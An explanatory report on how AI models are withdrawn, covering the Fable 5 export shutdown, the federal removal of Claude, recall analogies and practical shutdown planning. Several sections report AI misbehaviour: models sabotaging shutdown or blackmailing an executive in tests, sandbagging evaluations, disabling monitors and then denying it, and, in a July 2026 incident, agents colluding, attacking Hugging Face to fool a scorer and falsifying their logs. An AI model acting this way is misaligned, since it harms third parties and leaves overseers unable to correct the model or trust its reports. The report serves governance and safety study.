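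Some workflows stayed on a replacement model after the shutdown ended. Cosmic, a software company whose customers build automated workflows on these models, wrote in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that any workflow rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay there until its owner changed it back.

The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tried to measure the movement with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. It counted tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

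| Week | All prompts, trillion tokens | Anthropic's share | Share of GLM, a Chinese model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 19.1 percent | 0 |
| 9–15 June (Fable 5 online for three days) | 29 | 20.7 percent | 0 |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6 percent | 6.7 percent |

The post's conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's customers is hard to establish from these figures, because a new version, GLM-5.2, came out on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price and would have gained users anyway. MiniMax, another Chinese supplier, lost 4.3 percentage points between the second week and the fourth, more than Anthropic's 3.1, although no government had restricted MiniMax's models. Anthropic also handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, compared with 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 appeared, so most of its customers on OpenRouter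 had probably returned to its older models.

The shutdown made foreign customers worry about more than losing one model. Marc Warner, the head of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall (2026), in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, that almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access. Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI does not remove that risk, because both companies are American. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected the order to increase demand for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can keep and run a copy. Neither the developer nor a government can switch those copies off remotely. The withdrawal was meant to keep a powerful model from foreign users, but it may have encouraged people to adopt models that are harder to withdraw.

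### The dispute over the order

Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix the flaws, and had turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading company could release a new model.

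Anthropic later tested its claim that the technique gave attackers nothing new. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders supported it. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

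Officials were as annoyed by Anthropic's attitude as by the jailbreak. A person familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials also claimed that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic's side says it told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

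If weaker models could do the same things, taking Fable 5 offline did little to reduce the danger from this technique. The better argument for the order is that one flaw in the safeguards suggested there might be others, and the model behind them was far more capable than its rivals. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Stopping also caused about as little disruption as it ever would, since customers had used Fable 5 for only three days. A fairly small probability of serious harm would have justified a short pause, but the government never published the evidence needed to estimate that probability.

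The legal basis was weak too. Lutnick relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the Commerce Department had never used. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model receives an answer but not the model's parameters or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to train a copy, but the essay expresses doubt that this possibility makes every answer an export. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

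S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none needed to. Nobody outside the department had to agree that the evidence was good enough, which helps explain how the government acted within a day of Amazon's call.

### The return in stages

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Mythos 5 was the riskier model, with fewer safeguards,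 but it came back first because its users were few and known to the government.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American organisations while the company negotiated access for its other partners.

Before the release, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and quick reports of serious jailbreaks.

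The FAA published its proposed conditions for the 737 MAX and took public comments, whereas Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled theirs in private. After the first stage, Axios noted that it was unclear how the government's concerns had been met. Anthropic says that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the withdrawal led to a modest technical improvement, but its larger effect was to make Anthropic cooperate more closely with the government.

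### Removing Claude from the US government

The government had already tried to remove Anthropic's Claude models from its own offices. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

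Civilian agencies acted within days, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department announced it was disabling Claude, then on 2 March told staff to identify what depended on it and look for alternatives. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons paused projects that used Claude.

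The Pentagon was slower to withdraw Claude. A memorandum of 5 March gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Claude from all their systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were still moving classified work to other companies' models on 11 September and hoped to finish by October. Anthropic had control over Fable 5 because of where that model ran, but the court found that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic therefore could not have sped up the Pentagon's withdrawal by switching the models off.

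Courts disagreed about the legality of the ban:

- On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked it with a preliminary injunction but delayed the effect for seven days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).
- In April an appeals court in Washington, which was considering a separate designation under another law, declined to suspend it.
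- On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.
- On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1, which let the Pentagon continue removing Claude (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to stop it doing certain military work. Lin saw no evidence for this, and noted that officials had kept negotiating with the company and later discussed using Mythos. Civilian agencies could still buy Claude in the autumn, under an offer of $1 per user that ran until 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

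Anthropic told the court that the ban could cost it billions in revenue, though according to PBS the size of its loss was "not fully clear" in April. FedScoop reported that by late March Anthropic knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its technology. The Pentagon had other suppliers ready, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the February order.

### Chatbots, cars and deleted models

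Companies and regulators have also stopped AI systems for other reasons, from a new product launch to a serious injury.

| System | Who stopped it | How quickly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | The day its successor launched | Angry users, some of whom had grown attached to it |
| Cruise robotaxis, October 2023 | California's motor vehicle department | The day of the order, 22 days after a serious injury | About 900 jobs, and eventually the whole service |
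| Tesla's Autopilot, December 2023 | Tesla, after an investigation by NHTSA | Update began within days of the recall; the investigation took over two years | Small, since drivers kept the feature |
| Waymo's freeway rides, November 2026 | California, then Waymo nationwide | Order of 11 November, with a wider pause soon after | Slower trips; city rides continued |

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, which it considered better. Many users disagreed, and some missed the warmth of a model they had come to treat as a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks' notice, when, by its own account, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. For people who valued GPT-4o's personality, a more capable model was a poor substitute. Waiting six months reduced the number of people affected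 more than launching GPT-5 had.

California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Another car had knocked her into its path. The state also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash. Two days after the suspension, Cruise parked its driverless cars nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The cars were easy to stop, but Cruise never regained enough trust to resume the service.

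Tesla's recall covered about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. Tesla sent them new software that gave drivers more warnings to pay attention, so the recall needed none of the parts or dealer visits that slowed the Takata recall. The update went out quickly, but NHTSA opened a second investigation in April 2024 into whether it worked, after updated cars had also crashed.

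California's order against Waymo was narrower. Several of its driverless cars had entered a closed construction area on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, according to the company, no one was hurt, and that Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Restricting the cars to streets they handled well cost much less than taking the whole fleet off the road.

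Authorities have occasionally ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 a federal court order required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. Deletion is more final than suspension, but these models were small and few outsiders depended on them. The orders also relied on the companies to find and delete every copy.

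After most of these withdrawals, people kept using AI. Fable 5's customers turned to other models, the Pentagon changed suppliers and ChatGPT's users got GPT-5. Cruise's passengers are the clearest exception, because they could still take a taxi with a human driver. The cases therefore show how quickly a company can withdraw one product while similar ones remain available. We can learn much less from them about what would happen if all leading models had the same fault and users had to manage without any of them.

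### How often anyone stops a harmful system

A list of famous withdrawals leaves out harmful systems that nobody stopped. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, looked for them in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Perez kept 1,213 of about 1,400 incidents, and two language models from different companies classified each one independently under rules fixed in advance. The models found no stop in roughly 80 percent of cases.

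Perez asked what was missing in cases where someone could have stopped an AI system but did not. In cases of false information, financial losses or harm to society, it was usually the legal or institutional authority to order a stop. In cases involving physical injuries or AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, it was usually the technical ability to stop the system. Giving a regulator more power would therefore help more with a fraudulent chatbot than with a machine that nobody can halt in time.

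The 80 percent figure needs some caution. The database depends heavily on news reports, and a journalist who describes a harm may never learn that the company quietly switched the system off a month later. If that happened in a quarter of the apparently unstopped cases, the true share would be

0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percent

which is still a majority. Systems that their makers stopped before they hurt anyone may not appear at all, while a single fake video may count as an incident although there was no continuing operation to stop. The figure describes reported incidents and cannot be read as the chance that a dangerous AI system will stay in use.

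Using two models guards against errors that only one of them makes, but they may share other errors because they were trained on much of the same text. It is also harder to judge whether a system could have been stopped than to record whether it was. A coder has to imagine who could have intervened, and a short news story may not mention whether the system had an off switch or who was allowed to use it. The split between legal and technical gaps is therefore less certain than the finding that most reported incidents ended without a recorded stop.

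## How withdrawing advanced AI would differ

Most AI withdrawals so far removed one product while similar ones stayed available. Experts disagree about whether anyone could withdraw advanced AI more widely. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" but a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". Older withdrawals are a good guide to only some of the obstacles.

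### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already published, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) recounts that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and that outside evaluators found the new version too flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because every existing copy would have kept working after OpenAI removed the files from its own page.

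Asbestos is the closest parallel because it stays in buildings after a ban. But a country that bans asbestos has a fixed amount left to remove, while a single remaining copy of an AI model can be copied for everyone who wants it.

How much the remaining copies matter depends on the danger. Suppose people hold a million copies of a model, and 99 percent of them delete theirs when asked. If the harm comes from the model giving bad medical advice, the deletions prevent about 99 percent of it. But if the harm comes from 1,000 holders who want to use the model for cyberattacks, they will keep their copies and the request may prevent almost none of it.

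The best reply is that old copies lose their appeal. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that organisations building on other developers' open models may reach a "dead end" if new releases stop, because they cannot rebuild a model from its weights alone. Cloud companies could also refuse to run a withdrawn model, which would put it out of reach of many users. These limits would discourage ordinary businesses, which want the latest model, much more than someone who needs only what the old copy can already do.

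Open-weight models are also close behind the best hosted ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, before OpenAI released it in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail by 6 to 12 months. If authorities discover a dangerous ability in a hosted model, they may therefore have less than a year before an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, has it too.

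Open-weight models cannot be recalled, which has some benefits. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it if a foreign government cuts off a supplier or a regulator wrongly orders a shutdown. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) opposes publishing the most capable models but accepts that open weights allow private use and independent auditing, and reduce dependence on a few companies.

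### The same fault in a hosted and an open-weight model

If researchers found the same serious fault in two equally capable models, one hosted and one open-weight, withdrawing one would go very differently from withdrawing the other.

| Task | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show the harm | The host can search its records, but outsiders need its permission | Anyone can test the model, but nobody can see how everyone uses it |
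| Order the stop | One company can cut off access within hours | Websites can remove the files and cloud companies can stop running them |
| Find a substitute | The host can move users to an older version | Each user has to choose to switch, and the old copy still works |
| Clear the stock in use | The host shuts down its own copies; customers' private installations need separate action | Every holder has to delete every copy, including modified ones |
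| Pay for the exit | The host loses sales, and customers lose working time | The developer may lose little, but users lose what they spent adapting the model |
| Decide on return | The host can repair the model and restore access in stages | The developer can publish a repaired version, but the faulty one remains available |

Outsiders can investigate a fault in an open-weight model more easily than they could investigate Vioxx. Merck held most of the evidence about the drug, and outsiders waited years for it. Any laboratory with enough computing power can look for the fault in an open-weight model without asking the developer.

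After that, the hosted model is easier to withdraw at almost every step. Its host can monitor use, block particular customers, update safeguards or discontinue the model. Someone with a copy of the open-weight model can remove its safeguards, retrain it, build it into another product and pass it on without the developer knowing. Casper and colleagues report that users have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Anyone trying to remove the copies in use would have to recognise all these variants. Carmakers struggled to find the owners of cars with Takata airbags even though they had registration records and knew which cars they had built.

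The greatest difference is in how the technology returns to service. The FAA could keep each 737 MAX on the ground until its airline had installed the new software. A company that hosts a model can likewise keep it offline until it is repaired, but nobody can make the holders of an open-weight model install a repair before they use it again.

### One model doing many jobs

People use the same AI model to write software, answer patients' questions and check invoices. Switching it off because of a danger in one of these jobs would interrupt them all. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that an operator can stop an AI agent by cutting off its computing power (RTL Today, *Debate over potential dangers*, 2026). He expects this to become harder as institutions automate more of their work, because it would also stop their legitimate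 activities.

CFCs also had many unrelated uses, from refrigerators to asthma inhalers. Governments banned them in general but exempted essential uses, and an AI model's host could similarly block only dangerous requests. But the uses of CFCs were easy to tell apart, whereas a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. Narrow restrictions on AI will therefore block some harmless work and miss some harmful work.

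Shared models can also make many organisations fail at the same time (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*). An organisation with a good fallback may still be stuck if its suppliers have none. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, for example, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

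### Substitutes with the same faults

A company that loses access to one AI model will probably switch to another, which may have the same fault. Similarly, some patients who stopped taking Vioxx switched to diclofenac, which also raised the risk of heart disease.

Tests have found some faults in models across the industry. Perez describes an experiment by Anthropic in which AI models worked for a simulated company that planned to shut them down. Leading models from five developers blackmailed the executive responsible in 79 to 96 percent of runs. The situation was artificial and the models date from 2025, but a customer who changed suppliers because of this result would have gained very little.

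Other faults occur in only one model or even one version, like the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, and then switching to another works well. Whoever orders a withdrawal therefore needs to test the likely substitutes as well as the suspect model, to see whether they share the fault.

### Workers who are no longer there

An organisation could also go back to doing the work without AI, but only if it still has people who know how. Suppose a company has 100 people who can do a job, gives the job to an AI system and stops hiring. If 15 percent of those people leave each year, then after five years

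100 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 44

remain. If the AI system has also let the company take on twice as much work, those 44 can handle only about 22 percent of it, even if they have not lost any of their skill. After ten years about 20 people remain, enough for 10 percent.

Germany's nuclear exit is the closest parallel. Trained staff retired or found other jobs after the reactors closed, which made a restart harder. AI instead becomes harder to stop, because workers leave while it is running.

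Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, considers growing dependence a more concrete risk than AI developing a will of its own, according to the AFP report in RTL Today. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that handing work to AI does not by itself mean people have lost control, because they may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Lost skills can be rebuilt, but training a new specialist can take years, and an emergency withdrawal might allow only hours.

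### Rivals who carry on

A company that withdraws its model loses customers to competitors that keep theirs, and governments worry about falling behind other countries. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one would be trivial to build. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. One argument against a kill switch was that systems built in the United States would overtake Britain anyway (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

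Competition also threatened the CFC treaty, and governments responded by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. That approach might work for AI chips, which few companies can make, but model files are much harder to stop at a border.

A rival's incentive to stop using a faulty model also depends on who the fault would harm. If a model deletes its own users' data, every company and country has a reason to stop using it. China grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did because its own passengers were at risk. But if a model is dangerous because it is good at attacking other people's computers, a hostile government may want it more after reading a warning about it.

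### Harm that moves faster than an order

The FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash, and an AI agent can take many actions in that time. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells a customer's investments faster than the customer can read the confirmations. Courts and agencies need time to gather evidence, so they are poorly placed to stop a catastrophe that happens in minutes.

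Chemical plants solved a similar problem with automatic shutdown. Sensors measure temperature and pressure, and when a reading crosses a preset limit, the system closes valves without waiting for a manager. An AI host could likewise cut off an agent that tries to reach a forbidden system. Automatic shutdown works for dangers that somebody has foreseen and can measure. Perez also cites a study of agents that gradually drift beyond their task, in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened.

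Unlike parking an aircraft, suddenly halting an AI system can itself cause harm, just as cutting the power to a chemical plant at the wrong moment can release gas that the operators meant to contain. A halted AI agent may leave behind half-finished payments, scheduled tasks and instructions that other programs are still following. The developer, the business using the agent and the cloud company can each stop part of this activity, but often none can stop all of it.

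### Systems that act against their own withdrawal

Unlike an airliner, an AI agent might try to stay in service. Almost any task is easier to finish if the agent keeps running, so an agent that plans well could resist being switched off even if it has no wish to survive.

In experiments, some AI models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. Perez reports that, in more than 100,000 trials of 13 models, some did this in up to 97 percent of runs, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over a user's.

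The rates were much lower in realistic situations. In a set of ordinary, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown in about 16 percent of cases, and other kinds of misbehaviour were more common. Models in the more contrived tests often suspected they were being tested. One deployed agent instead shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's.

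A model also needs other software to carry out its decisions. It can write a command to disable a shutdown program, but the command has no effect unless the surrounding system runs it. Whatever the model writes, an operator can cancel the agent's passwords or disconnect it if the agent cannot change those controls and the operator knows where it is running.

The evidence for withdrawing advanced AI is harder to protect, because the AI itself could distort it. When Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, people planned the deception, and prosecutors could charge them. But some AI models have deliberately done badly in tests of dangerous abilities, or disabled monitoring and then denied it. A company could therefore give a regulator false evidence without any employee lying.

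### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. Some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and worked together to cheat. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scoring worked so that they could fool it.

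The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it without knowing where it came from, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

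The incident is strong evidence that a company can fail to notice that it needs to stop something. OpenAI could have halted its agents at any time, but for about a week it did not know that they had broken into another company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. The outside investigators did not check this claim.

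The incident is also direct evidence that agents may falsify records. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries about what an agent had done. All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but a person investigating the agents would have read the same records.

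The attack is much weaker evidence that AI will resist withdrawal. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. When Hugging Face locked out the rest, some noticed they had lost access and waited. Several agents had volunteered to end their own runs early to gather information for the others, which would be surprising if they were determined to keep running.

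But nobody had told the agents that OpenAI planned to withdraw them, so the incident did not test how they would have reacted. The investigation mostly covered the week up to 13 July, although agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after that. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that she expected in August that within six months the best agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Those copies could then weaken the company's monitoring and bring in newer models. The July agents made little effort to hide from people. But if her forecast came true, a hosted model would lose its main advantage, because its owner would no longer know where all the copies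 were.

### What makes AI easier to withdraw

Some features of AI make it easier to withdraw than almost any physical product. Fable 5 went offline worldwide within hours, with no physical parts to collect, whereas the Takata recall covered 67 million airbag inflators. A host can also stop offering a model to some customers or for some tasks while keeping it available for others.

A host can bring back an older model just as quickly. A stored model does not deteriorate, whereas Germany cannot easily restart a reactor after workers have cut up its pipes. The host has to keep the files, compatible software and enough servers, and customers may have come to rely on things the older model cannot do. But customers will usually lose much less than they would with no model at all, and the host already knows many of the older model's faults.

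The most advanced AI also depends on equipment that few companies can supply. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that only one or a few companies can do cutting-edge work at several stages of the supply chain, and that the computing power leading models need is expensive and easy to track. CFC production was similarly concentrated in a few factories. Governments therefore have more control over training a new model than over running an old one, which takes far less computing power. More efficient methods could weaken this control.

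### One model, a whole class or further development

Withdrawing one model is far cheaper than withdrawing all models like it. Suppose 100 companies are spread evenly across five AI models, and each company gains 30 units a year from using AI. Switching to another model costs 2 units. If one model has a fault that would do 2,000 units of harm, withdrawing it for a year costs its 20 users 40 units, so it is worth stopping if the probability of the harm is above

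40 / 2,000 = 2 percent

If all five models share the fault, the possible harm is 10,000 units, but nobody has a substitute, so the cost of withdrawal is 3,000 units and the threshold rises to 30 percent. If warning signs suggest a 10 percent chance of harm, the authorities should withdraw a single faulty model but leave all five running if they share the fault, even though the expected harm is five times as large.

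Stopping further AI development differs from withdrawing AI because it leaves current products in place. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that governments could ban work on more advanced AI without taking away chatbots or self-driving cars. They argue that most people would barely notice, because few own large numbers of AI chips. They also point out that governments already restrict nuclear fuel, medicines and even hairdressing. They believe the main obstacle is that people don't yet understand that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

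Governments knew for decades that asbestos killed workers before they banned it, so understanding the danger of advanced AI may not be enough to make them withdraw it. But the victims of asbestos had little political power, whereas the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares predict would kill ministers and shareholders too. Governments that believed the prediction would have a much stronger motive to act than they had with asbestos. Convincing them before the disaster happens is harder than getting them to act once they are convinced.

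Others doubt that a ban could last, or that it would do more good than harm. AI Impacts quotes Matthew Barnett, who thinks an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state, and Nora Belrose, who fears that enforcing a ban would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. AI Impacts replies that ordinary regulation held back nuclear power in the United States for decades while the rest of society carried on. It also argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Most of its examples lasted about 50 years, so they support a long pause better than a permanent one.

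President Trump has said of AI systems that we "always have something to stop them", according to Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. That is reasonable for one hosted model whose owner knows where it is running. The AFP report in RTL Today quotes Thierry Poibeau, an AI expert at France's national research centre, as saying that nobody controls AI as a whole, so there is no single button to press. A ban on further development avoids much of this problem, but it would come too late if the dangerous fault was already in the models that people use every day.

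## Keeping the withdrawal of AI affordable

An organisation that relies on an AI model can do little about open-weight copies or foreign rivals, but it can make its own use of the model easier to stop. It has to do most of that work in advance. When President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, the health department still had to ask its staff what depended on it.

### Four questions about any stop

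Perez argues that a switch is only one part of stopping a technology, and asks four questions about any arrangement for doing so:

1. What can people actually stop, how quickly, and with what side effects?
2. Who has the authority to stop it?
3. What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
4. Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

The answers are easy for an escalator. It has a red button that anyone may press in an emergency, and nobody needs training to recognise a trapped rider. But people may still fail to act. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

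When Fable 5 was withdrawn, only the first question had a clear answer. Anthropic could cut off access within hours, but the company and the government disagreed about what evidence justified doing so and who should make the final judgment on the model's safety.

### An inventory and a named decision-maker

An inventory should list every task that uses the model, the model's version and supplier, the accounts it can use, and any work it has scheduled. It should also include software from other companies that calls the model in the background. Someone has to update the inventory whenever a team adopts a new tool, or it will go out of date, as the carmakers' address lists did in the Takata recall.

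Someone also needs the authority to switch the model off. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examined the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish and found that they name someone who can expand a model's use, but nobody who can pause or restrict it. The companies may have given someone that authority without announcing it, but outsiders cannot check.

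The person who notices a danger often can't act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California changed its rules so that any refinery employee can recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit can order one. A hospital could similarly let any nurse report a suspect AI system and let the duty manager switch it off without first asking the supplier.

Authority to stop an AI system is of little use if people hesitate to use it. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. Perez's study found no use of a stop in 972 AI incidents, though one was available in 340 of them. Regular drills would help, as would a promise not to punish anyone for a mistaken stop made in good faith.

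The organisation may also need its supplier's help. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* notes that some companies already put terms resembling a kill switch into their contracts with AI vendors.

### Deciding in advance what evidence is enough

If the organisation writes down beforehand what will trigger a response, it does not have to argue about this in an emergency. A trigger might be an error rate above a set level, or an agent's attempt to disable its own monitoring. The response can start small. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not passed, lists five possible responses: slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, moving its work to a backup and shutting it down. Disabling one ability costs less than a shutdown, so weaker evidence can justify it.

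Monitoring also has to be fast. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for AI agents. An agent that takes one action a second would complete 1,800 actions in that time.

Organisations that use a model often see its failures before the developer does. The EU's AI Act requires them to report a serious incident to the provider first and then to the authorities. Perez proposes that they report to both at once, which seems wise given the Vioxx case, in which the manufacturer held most of the evidence. Organisations should also keep their own logs where the AI system cannot alter them.

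### Shutting down in a safe order

Perez identifies six places to halt an AI agent: the model, the agent's connections to other services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Halting the agent at any of them leaves something unfinished, and cutting the power may also destroy the logs that investigators need.

For an agent that pays invoices, a sensible order might be:

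1. stop giving it new tasks;
2. cancel its access to the bank account;
3. cancel the payments it has scheduled;
4. copy its logs to a separate system;
5. stop the agent's program, and check from outside that no copy is still running;
6. have a person go through the half-finished payments.

In an emergency, the organisation should first cancel access to the account. It can also limit in advance what an agent can do irreversibly. Perez suggests holding large transfers before they settle and keeping deleted files recoverable, except where a delay would be dangerous.

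### How a fallback changes the decision

A fallback is a tested way of continuing the work without the withdrawn system. Suppose staff at a hospital group suspect that the AI model they use to sort referrals by urgency is missing urgent cases. The figures in this example are invented. The supplier needs a month to investigate, and if the fault is real, leaving the model on for that month will do $20 million of harm.

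Without a fallback, switching the model off for the month will cost $12 million, mostly in delayed treatment. Under the rule that a stop is worthwhile when *p* × *H* > *C*, the hospital should stop only if the probability of a fault is above

12 / 20 = 60 percent

Now suppose the hospital has trained staff who can sort the urgent referrals and an older model, known not to have the fault, for the rest. Stopping costs $3 million, including the fallback's own mistakes, and the threshold falls to

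3 / 20 = 15 percent

If the probability is 25 percent, based on the evidence, the hospital should stop using the model if it has the fallback and otherwise keep using it.

The fallback has to work as well as the hospital thinks it does. If a drill shows that a month without the model would cost $7 million, the threshold rises to 35 percent, and the same evidence no longer justifies stopping the model.

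Fallbacks also cost money every year, whether or not anyone uses them. Suppose this one costs $1 million a year. At a 25 percent probability, leaving the model on means an expected harm of $5 million, while stopping costs $3 million, so the fallback saves $2 million per warning. With one such warning every five years, it saves an average of $400,000 a year, which is less than it costs.

But the supplier or a government may withdraw the model too, as happened with Fable 5. If the hospital has a 10 percent chance each year of losing the model for a month, the fallback saves

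10 percent × ($12 million − $3 million) = $900,000

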